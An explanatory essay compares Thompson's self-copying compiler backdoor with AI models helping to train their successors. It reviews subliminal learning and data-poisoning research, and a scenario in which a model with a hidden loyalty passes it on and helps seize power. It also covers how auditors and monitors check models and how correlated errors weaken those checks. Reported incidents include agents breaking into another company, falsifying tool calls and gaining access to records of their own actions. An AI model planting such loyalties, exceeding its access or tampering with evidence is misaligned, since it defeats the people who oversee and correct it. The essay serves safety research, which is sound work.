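A language model, such as Anthropic's Claude, predicts the next token of a text from the tokens before it. Most tokens are words or parts of words. The predictions depend on numbers called weights, of which a large model has billions. Developers start with random weights, and a training program adjusts them in many small steps until the predictions fit an enormous collection of text. The developers then fine-tune this base model by continuing the training on smaller sets of chosen examples. They may also have the model answer questions, score the answers with a program or another model, and adjust the weights to raise the scores.

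| Compiler | AI model | What existing models can contribute |
|---|---|---|
| Source code | Training data, training code and a written specification of the behavior the developers want | Examples for the data, and much of the code |
| The compiler that translates it | The training process | Scores for the new model's answers, and repairs when the process fails |
| Executable | The weights | Nothing directly, since only the training process changes them |
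| Test suites, disassemblers and file comparisons | Evaluation code, graders that score test answers, and models that monitor other models | Any of these |

How much a reviewer can see depends on what the older model contributes to its successor. If it writes a malicious line into the training code, a careful reviewer can find that line in the source. Training examples are also text, but a reviewer may see nothing wrong with an example that changes the new model's behavior. Scores are even harder to review because each is only a number. A grader that gave slightly higher marks to answers praising one company would push the new model toward praising that company through millions of scores, none of them unusual by itself.

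### How much of this work AI does

Claude wrote more than 80 percent of the code that Anthropic added to its codebase in May 2026, according to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*. The share was in the low single digits before February 2025, when the company released Claude Code, a program that lets the model write and run code on a programmer's computer. The 80 percent covers only code that reached production. Company leaders have put the figure at 90 percent or more, counting scripts and experiments.

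Fortune (2026) reported in January that Claude Code had written about 90 percent of its own code. Its resemblance to a self-hosting compiler is limited. Claude Code is ordinary software with source code that people can read, and the model that writes this code is separate from it. Rewriting Claude Code doesn't change the model's weights.

The typical Anthropic engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, and the company says that human review is now a bottleneck. An automated Claude reviewer therefore reads proposed changes before anyone can merge them. Anthropic tested the reviewer on past changes and found that it would have caught about a third of the bugs behind earlier incidents on claude.ai. Engineers had written and missed those bugs, so the test is good evidence that Claude finds mistakes people overlook, but much weaker evidence that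 it finds its own.

Claude also works on the training process. When a routine upgrade began crashing tens of thousands of training jobs, an engineer gave Claude access to the computers and little more than some text about the problem. Claude found the debugging setting responsible in about two hours. In a standard test, Anthropic gives each new model code that trains a small AI model and asks it to speed the code up while still passing the correctness checks. Claude Opus 4 made the code about 3 times as fast in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast in April 2026.

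A broader measure appeared in September 2026. Raj, in *AI is now building AI*, explains that Anthropic rated its research and development on a scale by the research group Epoch AI. The scale runs from AL0, where AI plays no part, to AL5, where it works without human involvement. At AL4 the AI "leads", meaning it does most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. The share of work at AL4 rose from less than 1 percent in February to 26 percent in August. More than 90 percent was at AL3 or above, where AI does at least large parts of the work under close direction. No area Anthropic measured had reached AL5.

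Anthropic based the ratings on internal records such as Slack messages, according to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*. In the post that introduced the index, it noted that it had used its own models to make the ratings. A measure of how much Claude does therefore depends partly on Claude's judgement. Nobody would plant a backdoor to distort a progress statistic, but the same arrangement occurs in several of the company's other measurements:

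- Claude solved 76 percent of the most open-ended programming tasks in May 2026, but another copy of Claude decided which attempts had succeeded.
- Anthropic picked 129 moments at which its researchers had taken a wrong turn, and asked various Claude models what they would do next. A separate Claude, which could see how the work had turned out, preferred the best model's suggestion to the researcher's choice in 64 percent of cases.

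The company checked the second judge for bias by repeating the test with 127 moments when the researcher had chosen well. The judge preferred the models' suggestions only about 20 percent of the time, so it evidently doesn't always favor models related to it. The check could still have missed a smaller bias, or a shared blind spot about what counts as good research.

People also see only a small part of what the models do. In August, about 30,000 AI agents, copies of a model that carry out tasks on their own, were working at any one time on Anthropic's most-used internal platform. A monitor checks every action before an agent carries it out, and that month it blocked about 21,000 of more than a billion decisions. Another system flags about 100,000 records of agents' work each week, and about 50 of those reach a person after more automated review. How independent these checks are depends on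 which models do the monitoring and who built them.

### Traits that pass through numbers

The closest experimental parallel to a backdoor passing from one compiler to the next is subliminal learning, which Alex Cloud and colleagues reported in 2025 and published in *Nature* in 2026. A "teacher" model passes a trait to a "student" model through data unrelated to the trait. The researchers tested preferences for animals and misalignment (a general tendency to behave in ways the developers didn't intend), using number sequences, code or written-out reasoning as the data.

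At the University of Zurich, van der Weijden, Brack and Báez Santamaría (2026), in *Reproducing and Evaluating the Generalizability of Subliminal Learning in Open-Weight Models*, repeated the animal experiment with models that anyone can download. It has these steps:

1. They tell a model in its system prompt, the standing instructions it receives before a conversation, that it loves a certain animal and thinks about it all the time. This model is the teacher.
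2. They have the teacher continue sequences of numbers 30,000 times.
3. They discard answers that contain anything except correctly formatted numbers, and keep 10,000 of the rest.
4. They fine-tune a fresh copy of the original model, without the instruction about the animal, on those answers. This copy is the student.
5. For comparison, they fine-tune another copy on numbers from a model that received no such instruction.
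6. They ask both copies to name their favorite animal.

The students generally named the teacher's animal more often than the comparison copies did. The effect was larger with politicians. A model called Qwen named Donald Trump as its favorite politician in about 0.06 percent of answers after training on ordinary numbers, and in about 78 percent after training on numbers from a teacher that had been told to love him.

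Inspecting the numbers would not have prevented this. The team trained a simple statistical classifier to tell the teachers' sequences from ordinary ones. Given one of each, it would pick the teachers' sequence about 53 percent of the time, barely better than chance.

Cloud and colleagues found that a trait passed on when teacher and student had the same base model, and not when their base models had started from different random weights. A toy example shows why this might matter. Suppose that two tiny models, A and B, each have a single weight, w, which starts at 1. Both answer a number question with w. Model A answers an animal question with 3w, and model B answers it with 4 − w. The teacher is a copy of A whose weight someone has changed to 2. Both students then learn to give the teacher's answer to the number question, and nothing else:

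| Model | Weight | Number answer | Animal answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| A and B at the start | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| Teacher, made from A | 2 | 2 | 6 |
| Student made from A | 2 | 2 | 6 |
| Student made from B | 2 | 2 | 2 |

At the start, nobody could tell models A and B apart by their answers. After the same training on numbers, the student made from A gives the teacher's animal answer, while the student made from B moves away from that answer.

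Real models have far more weights, so the general result is weaker. Let the student start with weights w and the teacher have weights w + d, where d is the small change that gave it the trait. Let J be the table of how much each output changes when each weight changes. The teacher's outputs then differ from the student's by about Jd. If the training program reduces the squared difference in a small step of size η, the student's weights change by

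```
step = η Jᵀ J d
```

and the part of that step that points in the direction of d is proportional to

```
d · step = η |J d|²
```

A square can't be negative, so the student never moves away from the teacher, whatever the training data are about. If the student had started from different weights, the difference between the two models' outputs would also include every other difference between them, and the argument would fail. The result doesn't show how large the movement is or whether it is enough to produce the trait.

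This is similar to the vertical tab, whose number came from the parent compiler, not the source. The teacher's numbers don't mention owls, and their effect on a student depends on the student's existing weights. But the signal is present in the training data, even if no reader can recognise it, whereas Thompson's backdoor appeared nowhere in the source code.

### How far the effect extends

Later experiments have weakened the rule about shared base models. In *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) used families of small models whose developers had varied one ingredient at a time. Most are Pythia models with about 160 million weights. The team fine-tuned many students with different settings and counted how many were more likely to name the teacher's animal than any comparison student was.

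| Teacher and student | Students above every comparison student | Median gain among those students |
|---|---|---|
| The same Pythia model | 97 percent | 35.3 percentage points |
| Same initial weights, different order of training text | 47 percent | 6.0 points |
| Different initial weights, same order | 16 percent | 1.9 points |
| Different initial weights and order | 19 percent | 0.8 points |
| A Pythia model and one from another family, OLMo | 14 percent | 2.5 points |

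None of these shared ingredients is strictly necessary, since even the last two rows contain far more successes than chance would produce. Unrelated models usually pass on very little, but in one case a student gained 61 points from a teacher that shared neither its initial weights nor the order of its training text. Tang and colleagues also cite two other groups that passed preferences between model families through ordinary prose, after filtering out any mention of the preference. For an auditor, an unrelated model is therefore a better choice than a related one, but it could still be affected.

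The signal can be simple. Tang and colleagues recorded how often each number occurred in a teacher's answers, then generated new sequences by drawing numbers at random in those proportions. These sequences passed on 40 to 92 percent of the preference in Pythia models, but only 5 to 36 percent in OLMo models. Simon Schrodi and colleagues traced the effect in other models to a few "divergence tokens", positions at which teachers with different traits would have chosen different tokens. The effect mostly disappeared when they left those positions out of the training, according to *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (2026).

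Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, consider subliminal learning fragile. LoRA is a form of fine-tuning that saves computing resources by leaving the original weights alone and training a small adjustment to them. A higher rank lets the adjustment store more. Before fine-tuning, a Qwen model named the wolf as its favorite animal in 8.9 percent of answers. After training on numbers generated by a teacher model that favored wolves, the rate was 1 percent at rank 2, 50 percent at rank 32 and 10 percent at rank 512. The effect disappeared when the team adjusted all the weights instead of using LoRA.

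The preference also depended on the system prompt. One student, fine-tuned under a prompt that began "You are ChatGPT", named the wolf in 98 percent of its answers under that prompt but in less than 1 percent under Qwen's usual prompt. The training prompt acted much like a backdoor trigger, although nobody designed it as one. A tester who used only Qwen's usual prompt would have missed the preference.

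Nief and colleagues conclude that subliminal learning is an "unstable channel for behavioral transmission". Their title seems too strong, since Tang and colleagues produced the effect in a Pythia model while adjusting all its weights. The models and settings differed, so both results may be correct. The Zurich team's results also vary by model. Ministral showed almost no effect, while Qwen became less likely to name elephants, dogs and tigers after training on numbers from teacher models that favored those animals. The trained Qwen models also gave a proper answer to the animal question only about half the time, down from 99 percent, a drop that an ordinary test would have detected.

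The copies are inexact, too. *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (2026) reports that when teacher models were made to favor particular colors, their students often favored similar colors as well. Thompson's compiler would have failed if its copies had been merely similar, but a child model with a slightly different preference from its parent still works, and a test that looked only for the parent's preference might miss the new one.

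### A loyalty that passes itself on

All these experiments involve one step, from a teacher to a student, and people set up every part of it. Tom Davidson describes a longer chain in *ML research directions for preventing catastrophic data poisoning*, a rough note that the research group Forethought published in January 2026. In his scenario, an attacker corrupts a model's training data to give it a hidden goal, such as advancing one person's interests and passing the same loyalty on to other powerful AI systems. The attacker might be a foreign government, an employee of an AI company or an AI system that already has harmful goals. Later, when AI does almost all of the company's research and development, the loyal model tampers with that work so that its successors have the loyalty too. Eventually every advanced system the company makes shares it, and together they seize power for the attacker.

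This scenario has all the parts of a trusting-trust attack. Advancing the person's interests corresponds to the change to `login`, and passing on the loyalty corresponds to the change Thompson's compiler made when it compiled itself. Davidson also considers a version in which the hidden goal stays inactive until the model sees a password, similar to how "codenih" worked. In the version without a password, the model always pursues the goal and judges for itself what would serve it.

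There is no documented case of a model passing a hidden loyalty to its successor. Davidson thinks such attacks could become catastrophic only when AI systems are much more capable than they are now and about as good at AI research as human experts. He thinks behavioral tests could probably catch a secret loyalty today. Anthropic's figures are consistent with his timing, since Claude doesn't yet do any measured part of the research entirely by itself.

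Waiting for full automation may be too late, however. In its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026), the evaluation group METR assessed Anthropic's argument that its model Claude Opus 4.6 posed little risk through automated research. METR objected that the argument overlooked how much AI could speed up research before fully automating it. It also doubted the survey evidence, because its own research had found that people answer such surveys inaccurately. The first objection also applies to Davidson's chain, since a model that leads a quarter of the work under supervision still has some opportunities to interfere, though fewer than one that does everything.

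### Where the comparison breaks down

Wheeler's definition of correspondence requires a source that specifies what the executable should do, and a model's weights have no such source. Training data don't specify behavior in that sense, because the model is supposed to handle questions that don't appear in the data. The written specification describes the intended behavior, but no program translates it line by line into weights, and many different sets of weights could fit it equally well. If an auditor repeated a training run and got exactly the same weights, she would know that the developers had described the run correctly. She would still not know what the model does, because she would have no readable source to consult, whereas an auditor whose compiler has passed DDC can read its source.

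Training is also noisy. DDC works only because two honest builds of a compiler can be identical. Two honest training runs usually differ, because the random initial weights, the order of the text and small rounding differences all affect the result. The models in the second row of Tang and colleagues' table had the same initial weights and training text, and changing the order of the text alone reduced the median gain from 35 points to 6. An auditor therefore can't rely on a simple bit-by-bit comparison of two models and has to judge their behavior instead.

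Noise can also help by making accidental inheritance less reliable. If each generation passes on 60 percent of a trait's strength, about 8 percent remains after five generations, whereas the backdoor in Thompson's compiler would survive a hundred generations intact. Noise is a weaker defence against the attack Davidson describes, because a model that pursued a loyalty as a goal might notice that a successor had received only a weak copy and try again.

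Accidents are much more important here than with compilers. Wheeler could set them aside, since nobody writes a self-copying backdoor by mistake, but models acquire serious faults without any attacker. Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned models on insecure code, and the models then behaved badly on quite different subjects, as Nief and colleagues summarise. In July 2026, during a security test, OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, though nobody is known to have planted that behavior. Ghaffary reports in *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development* that OpenAI later paused some of its training. METR investigated the break-in and wrote in August that the agents seemed mainly to have been trying to find out how the test's scoring program worked.

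Anthropic says that rare misalignment of this kind could "compound as the models build their successors", becoming more frequent and harder to understand. The experiments on subliminal learning neither test this nor rule it out. Accidental faults also weaken the argument for checking one company's model with another's. Companies train on much of the same public text, so two models may fail on the same inputs without sharing an ancestor, as Knight and Leveson's separately written programs did. But nobody has adjusted an accidental fault to escape the usual tests, so testing is more likely to find one than to find a backdoor that acts on two programs.

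A capable model wouldn't need self-copying code. Thompson's backdoor recognised programs by exact pieces of text, a weakness that McDermott's disguises exploited. This fragility has helped the defenders of compilers, but a capable model wouldn't share it, because it can understand what a program is for however it is written. If the model had a lasting goal, it could pursue that goal by any means available when it worked on its successor, including means the attacker had never thought of.

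A goal that influences a model all the time gives auditors more evidence to find than a trigger that waits for one line of source code, because it affects far more of the model's behavior. A model that favored one politician in its advice, summaries and code would leave evidence in many places. If the goal stays inactive until someone supplies a password, auditors lose this advantage and have to look for something as rare as the `login` line.

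These differences support a good case that the comparison is misleading. A parent compiler determines every byte of its child, while an older model is only one of many influences on a new one, along with human-written text and the developers' decisions. Inheritance between models is partial, depends on details of the training and sometimes doesn't happen. Cox's remark that attackers have easier methods than Thompson's also applies to AI companies, whose employees and servers are obvious targets. Someone who took the compiler story too literally might spend years looking for a self-copying fault and neglect ordinary ones.

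This criticism is convincing about how faults spread, at least for the models of 2026. It is less convincing about audits, because a fault can defeat an audit without spreading. If copies of one model write and review the code, they have the same weights and blind spots from the start, so the reviewer can miss the author's mistakes.

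## What could give an independent check on AI audits

A company whose model misses its own mistakes can have someone else do the review. Whether that helps depends on the new reviewer. The conditions that make DDC work suggest five questions to ask:

1. Is there a readable reference? DDC ties an executable to source code that a person can read. Without a reference, a check can only show that two things agree.
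2. Is the checker free of descent from the suspect? A common ancestor can put the same fault on both sides.
3. Is the comparison exact? Nobody has to judge whether two files are identical.
4. Can other people repeat the process? If they can, they don't have to trust the first auditor.
5. Can the defender choose the checker afterwards? An attacker can't prepare for a compiler that the auditor picks later.

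Possible checks on an AI system include an auditor model from a different source, a repeated training run, tests of the auditor on models with known faults, and outside investigators.

### Asking a different model

An auditor model from another developer is the closest equivalent to DDC's second compiler. Its weights come from a separate training run, so it probably doesn't contain a backdoor planted in the suspect model, unless the attacker reached both companies or both models trained on the same poisoned text. Unrelated models also seldom pass traits to each other through subliminal learning. But models can make the same accidental mistakes even if they have no common ancestor, as Knight and Leveson's programs did.

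Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, measured how often two models that both answer a question wrongly choose the same wrong answer. Across 71 models and 14,042 multiple-choice questions, this happened about 60 percent of the time. Random choice among the three wrong answers would give 33 percent. In a larger collection of 349 models, where most questions had more options, the rate was 42 percent, against 13 percent by chance.

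Models from the same company agreed on wrong answers more often, and so did pairs of more accurate models, even from different companies. When a model from Google and one from a company called Writer were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 99.9 percent of the time. Kim and colleagues knew of no publicly stated connection between the two, so an auditor going by company names would have thought them independent.

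Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, corrected for the fact that good models agree often simply because both are right. Two unrelated models that each answer 90 percent of questions correctly will both be right on 81 percent and both be wrong on 1 percent, so chance alone puts them on the same side 82 percent of the time. In its simplest form, the similarity of two models is

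```
(observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)
```

If these two models agreed 91 percent of the time, their similarity would be 0.09 / 0.18, or 0.5. Goel and colleagues refined the measure so that two different wrong answers count as a disagreement. They sorted 130 models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model with those from other developers in its group. More accurate models made more similar mistakes.

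Goel and colleagues also had nine models mark other models' written answers without an answer key. All nine gave higher marks to models whose mistakes resembled their own, even after the researchers controlled for the answering models' actual accuracy. A large Qwen model marked a small Qwen model's answers right 71 percent of the time and a Llama model's 67 percent, although the small Qwen model had scored 41 percent and the Llama model 51 percent on multiple-choice versions of the questions. The researchers note that this is a correlation and does not show that similarity causes the higher marks.

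More recent models are no more independent. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, tested GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5, which come from three companies. Each model had to pick the better of two answers in 400 cases where the researchers had a trusted label. The models were right 91 to 93 percent of the time, but their errors had a correlation of 0.56, on a scale where 0 means no relation and 1 means that they always fail on the same cases. A formula from survey statistics converts this into the number of independent judges that would provide the same amount of information. For n judges with an average correlation of r,

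```
effective judges = n / (1 + (n − 1) r)
```

With n = 3 and r = 0.56, the result is about 1.4.

Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, applied the same formula to nine models from seven families and got 2.2 effective votes. The models had to decide whether one sentence implies another, contradicts it or does neither. All nine gave the same answer on 319 of 1,000 items, and 29 of those unanimous answers were wrong. Nine independent judges of that quality would almost never be unanimously wrong. Kohli counted an answer as wrong if it differed from the majority of 100 people. Some of the sentences are ambiguous, so a few of the shared errors may be reasonable readings. Ambiguity can't be the whole explanation, though, because human annotators had 5.8 effective votes.

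The pattern appears across different kinds of tasks. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports an average error correlation of 0.77 for GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 forecasting questions, compared with 0.1 to 0.3 for typical human forecasters. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a majority vote of 15 models answered 84.3 percent of legal questions correctly, while the best single model answered 90.5 percent. At least one of the 15 was right on 98.4 percent of the questions, but you can't tell which one from a majority vote.

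### What an older model adds

An older model, like an old compiler, can't have been designed to target a suspect that didn't exist yet. Its mistakes may also be less like the suspect's. Hossain and colleagues tested five small open models from earlier generations, and their errors had a correlation of only 0.07 with those of the leading models. However, the small models chose the better answer only 66 percent of the time.

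We can use these averages to compare two ways of pairing judges. If the judges are wrong with probabilities p and q, the chance that both are wrong is

```
pq + r √( p(1 − p) q(1 − q) )
```

There were only two answers to choose from, so two judges who are both wrong also agree, and nobody notices the mistake.

| Pair of judges | Both wrong, so nobody notices | They disagree, so someone has to look |
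|---|---|---|
| Two leading models, if their errors were independent | 0.6 percent | 15 percent |
| Two leading models, with the measured correlation | 4.8 percent | 6 percent |
| A leading model and a small older one | 3.6 percent | 35 percent |

The weaker partner lets fewer mistakes through unnoticed than a second leading model, but it causes more than five times as many disputes. People need to settle these disputes, and a vote won't help if they don't have time. Hossain and colleagues found that a panel of eleven leading and small models was equivalent to 3.8 independent judges, yet its majority vote was right 91.5 percent of the time, compared with 93.3 percent for the three leading models. This suggests using an older model to raise questions for people, not to outvote better models.

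Song (2026), in *When Does a Second Model Help?*, ran a test closer to a real audit. Claude Opus 4.6 had written 30 pieces of code, tutorials and presentation scripts, which contained 150 planted errors. Two reviews by fresh sessions of the same model found 42.7 percent of the errors. One such review plus one by OpenAI's GPT-5.4 found 56.7 percent. But this was not significantly more than two reviews by GPT-5.4 found, so the gain may have come from GPT-5.4 being a better reviewer rather than from using a different model.

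Song also found a problem in the records of the comparison reviews that used only Claude. The reviewers were supposed to be separate, but the Claude session that ran the reviews also wrote down the results, without keeping the raw output. In one run, 92 percent of the descriptions of findings appeared word for word in the script that created the files. Song excluded that run and calls the rest of those records unverified.

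Knowing which companies made two AI models is a poor guide to whether their errors are independent. In *Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?* (2026), the two models with the most similar errors were a Gemma model from Google and a Qwen model from Alibaba. Their errors were more alike than those of two Qwen models of different sizes. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) recommends measuring how correlated the models' errors are, and measuring again whenever a developer updates a model. Wheeler could use a compiler's history to argue that it was independent, but auditors have to test AI models for independence.

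In the summer of 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic each ran their own safety tests on the other's released models, and both published their results that August. This exchange does quite well on the question about choosing the checker afterwards, because neither company could train its models against tests it hadn't seen. Rivals also have a motive to find faults, though a company that expects to be tested in return may soften its criticism. But the testers saw only how the finished models behaved, and had no readable account of what was in them.

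### Repeating the training run

An auditor could also check whether a company has described its model's origin truthfully by repeating the training from the recorded data, code and starting weights, then comparing the resulting weights with the company's. This is a regeneration check for a model, and unlike a judgement about behavior, it can end in an exact comparison.

Comparing training runs is difficult because even honest runs usually differ, partly due to rounding. Suppose a computer keeps only three digits and has to add 100, 0.4 and 0.4. If it starts with 100 + 0.4, it rounds the result to 100, then adds the other 0.4 and rounds to 100 again. If it adds the two small numbers first, it gets 100.8, which rounds to 101. In a large training run, thousands of processors share the work, and the order in which they combine their partial sums can vary. Each step starts from the result of the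 previous one, so tiny differences spread to all the weights.

Developers can fix the order of the training data, the random seeds and the software versions, but different types of processor may still round differently. Megha Srivastava, Simran Arora and Dan Boneh solved this on a small scale in *Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism* (2024). They calculated with more digits than the model needed and recorded how to round the borderline cases. They could then repeat the training of a GPT-2 model with 117 million weights exactly on three types of Nvidia processor, though today's largest models have thousands of times as many weights.

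Repeating a whole run would also take about as much computing as the original. To reduce this, the company could save the weights at regular intervals and publish a hash of each copy as it goes. The auditor would later repeat a few randomly chosen stretches of the run and compare the results with the saved copies. The company can't know in advance which stretches she will pick, and it can't change the saved copies without changing their hashes.

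How well this works depends on how much tampering there was. Suppose a run has 1,000 stretches and the auditor repeats ten. She has about a 65 percent chance of finding at least one altered stretch if someone tampered with 100 of them, but only a 1 percent chance if someone tampered with one. Spot checks would catch a company that lied about most of its training much more easily than an intruder who added a little poisoned data once.

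Davidson's note for Forethought recommends a tamper-proof record of all the data that goes into a model, so that nobody can add something unnoticed. Auditors could search the record for poisoned data, and repeating the training could show whether anything was missing from it. Davidson also suspects that AI companies don't yet reliably prevent someone from replacing a widely used model. If so, customers may not be using the weights that the auditors tested. Comparing hashes would reveal a replacement with almost no effort if the auditors could see what was actually running, so this seems a sensible place to start.

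Matching weights would confirm the company's account of the data and code, but wouldn't show that the model was safe. A poisoned example in the recorded training data would have the same effect in the auditor's run as in the company's. So would a list of numbers that an older model generated and that carried one of that model's preferences. If the auditor uses the same libraries and processors, she would also repeat any fault in them, much as Debian's rebuilders would repeat a backdoor in GCC.

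### Testing the auditor on planted faults

Wheeler showed that DDC can expose a real backdoor by testing it on a Lisp compiler he knew was corrupt. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) provides a similar test for AI auditors. It contains 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B, an open model, each given one of 14 hidden behaviors and then trained not to admit it. Some versions flatter every user, and others subtly favor Russia's interests in policy discussions. The behavior most like a self-copying fault is hiding messages about AI welfare in the output only when the task appears to be producing synthetic data, which developers often use to train other models.

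The auditor was an agent running on Claude Haiku 4.5. It could always talk to the model under test, and in most trials it had one extra tool. At the end it made ten guesses about the hidden behavior, and another language model decided whether any of them was right. The researchers ran each combination of model and tool 16 times. These are some of the results, averaged over all 56 models:

| What the auditor could use | Share of audits that named the behavior |
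|---|---|
| Conversation only | 35.5 percent |
| A helper model that writes many texts for the suspect to continue | 58.0 percent |
| A helper model that gets the suspect to write the user's messages | 53.2 percent |
| Reports from Petri, an automated testing program | 30.9 percent |
| Changes to the suspect's internal calculations meant to make it more honest | 22.3 percent |

The last two tools made the auditor worse. Models altered to be more honest often admitted to faults they didn't have, and the agent wasted time investigating those faults. Agents also neglected good tools. When they had a simpler tool that made the suspect continue a text without the helper model, they did not use it in two thirds of the runs.

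The results depended heavily on how the researchers planted the behavior. Some models learned it from documents describing it, then received the weaker of two kinds of training against confessing. The auditor named the behavior in 51.3 percent of audits of these models, averaged across tools. The figure was 22.2 percent for models that learned it from example conversations and received the stronger training. For this second group, no tool improved on plain conversation by more than 2.1 percentage points.

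Researchers who plant faults in a model know what they put in, so they can check the auditor's answer against it, as a programmer with an ASCII chart can check the value a compiler gives for a vertical tab. This is the best argument for judging AI auditors by their results instead of their origins. If an auditor finds known faults at a known rate in many kinds of model, it may not matter much who built it. Doctors similarly accept a blood test because it gives the right result for patients whose condition they already know. Sheshadri and colleagues released the models and the agent, so anyone can repeat the experiment and plant new faults that no existing auditor has seen.

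But the success rate applies only to faults like the planted ones. The researchers planted each fault through brief, narrow extra training, which tends to change a small, recognisable part of the model. They acknowledge that a fault that develops gradually during ordinary training may be more diffuse and harder to find. All 56 models had a planted fault and the auditor always made ten guesses, so the results don't show how often it would report a fault in a sound model, which a company also needs to know when deciding whether to release a model.

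The experiment also relied on related models, since one Claude model wrote the example conversations and another investigated the results. Human teams have played similar auditing games, but far less often, because people who have learned the answer can't play the same game again. If an auditor has a hidden fault of its own, a good score could be quite misleading, just as Thompson's compiler could pass almost any test suite.

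### Investigators from outside

After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, OpenAI invited outside investigators. Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, worked at the company's offices for six days over three visits. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes the terms in unusual detail:

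| Part of the investigation | What the investigators had |
|---|---|
| Questions | Seven agreed in advance, one of them added at OpenAI's request |
| Period | 26 June to 13 July, chosen by OpenAI |
| Evidence | About 1,300 transcripts of agents' work, and more than 70,000 messages and files that the agents had exchanged |
| Main model involved | No access, because OpenAI had shut it down and encrypted it |
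| Company systems | No direct access, but they could request data |
| People | Conversations with nine OpenAI researchers |
| Publication | OpenAI could remove any non-public information |
| Money | No payment, but about $400,000 of free use of OpenAI's models |

OpenAI first gave the outside investigators about 285 transcripts, which it had selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. After they pointed out the gaps, it provided 1,196, selected simply by whether the agent had used the main message board. The investigators then picked 100 messages at random, tried to trace each to an agent in the collection, and estimated that those agents had written well over 95 percent of the relevant messages. The estimate didn't rely on OpenAI's assurances, but it did rely on the company's copy of the messages.

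The tools were less independent. The transcripts were far too long for three people to read, so the investigators had GPT-5.6 Sol agents do most of the analysis, which ran to more than a thousand pages. GPT-5.6 Sol was also one of the models under investigation, and copies of it had produced 122 of the 1,196 transcripts. METR doesn't suggest that the analysis agents protected those copies, and attributes the errors it noticed to poor judgement and complicated data. But the investigators couldn't check most of the work by hand, and wrote that they had to defer to the agents "to a substantial extent in practice".

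An older open model from another developer could have read a sample of the same transcripts on OpenAI's computers, so the transcripts would not have left the company. The investigators could then have concentrated on the places where the two models disagreed. This would have taken time they didn't have, and the older model might well have been worse at following the technical details, but the comparison would still have given them some evidence about Sol's blind spots.

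The agents under investigation could also have altered the evidence. About 7 percent of the transcripts contained tool calls that the agents had falsified, apparently as small experiments. By 19 July, the agents had administrator access to the computers that held the message board, and OpenAI copied the messages the next day. METR thinks the agents probably didn't change the record in any important way, but it can't rule out that they did.

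METR states that OpenAI removed nothing important from the report except where the text mentions it. It also admits that some of its judgement calls in drafting took into account whether companies would invite investigators again. One reader, commenting on the LessWrong copy of *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning*, objected that OpenAI had imposed very restrictive terms while taking full credit for an independent investigation. The reader wanted investigators to have the kind of access that the US National Transportation Safety Board has after a plane crash, required by law if necessary.

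This criticism of the arrangement seems fair, but it is hard on the investigators, who disclosed its limits. METR had already proposed a broader kind of investigation in July. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*, such an investigation could take weeks or months, and would examine whether particular training runs had reinforced the misbehavior and whether the company's remedies would address the cause. The August investigation didn't cover either question.

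For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR more non-public information and more editorial independence than outside evaluators had received before. METR concluded that the companies' internal agents plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start small "rogue deployments" (copies operating outside the company's control), but couldn't make them very robust. METR tentatively planned to repeat the exercise in late 2026.

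In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed the company to embedded evaluators, outside testers who work inside an AI company. Sam Altman promised that OpenAI would match this, according to the news agency ANI. In October METR reported that one of its employees and one from Redwood spent three weeks trying to get past OpenAI's system for monitoring its own agents and found several new vulnerabilities. A METR employee had done the same at Anthropic in the spring, with similar results. In October and November METR also published reviews of two parts of Anthropic's August risk report.

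These visits are good evidence that outsiders find things a company's own staff have missed. But a tester who leaves after three weeks isn't embedded in the sense of the pledge, and a company that can end the arrangement has some influence over the tester. It also matters a lot whether evaluators can freely choose what to examine after a problem appears, or only within limits set by the company.

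### Whether the checks add up

| Check | Readable reference? | Free of descent? | Exact comparison? | Repeatable by others? | Defender chooses last? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model from another developer or generation | No | Partly, since separate models make similar errors | No | Partly, since answers can vary | Yes |
| Repeated training | Only for the data and code | Only if the software and processors differ | Yes | In principle, but the data are usually secret | Yes, for the stretches to repeat |
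| Auditor tested on planted faults | Yes for the test models, no for the suspect | Often not | Partly, since a model marks the guesses | Yes | Yes, for the faults to plant |
| Outside investigators | No | The people are, but their tools may not be | No | No, because the evidence is confidential | Only within the agreed scope |

One could argue that these checks are enough because a fault would have to get past all of them. Repeated training can expose data that someone slipped in, and planting known faults can test the auditors. A rival's model is unlikely to have the same backdoor, and outside investigators can demand evidence that the company left out. If each check missed 40 percent of faults independently, all four would miss only about 2.6 percent.

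The faults that have caused trouble so far also weren't subtle. When about 700 agents attack another company, they leave a lot of evidence. Davidson thinks even a secret loyalty would probably show up in behavioral tests today.

The main objection is that the checks may not be independent. Language models did much of the reading in the audits by Sheshadri's team and METR, and will probably do more as the amount of material grows. As an invented example, suppose that a fifth of all faults can't be detected by any of the four checks, and that each check independently misses a quarter of the rest. Each check then misses 40 percent overall, and all four together still miss just over 20 percent. Adding a fifth check of the same kind would barely change this. Hossain's and Kohli's results show that such shared blind spots exist. Repeated training doesn't share them because it doesn't examine behavior,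 but for the same reason it can't find a fault that came from the recorded data.

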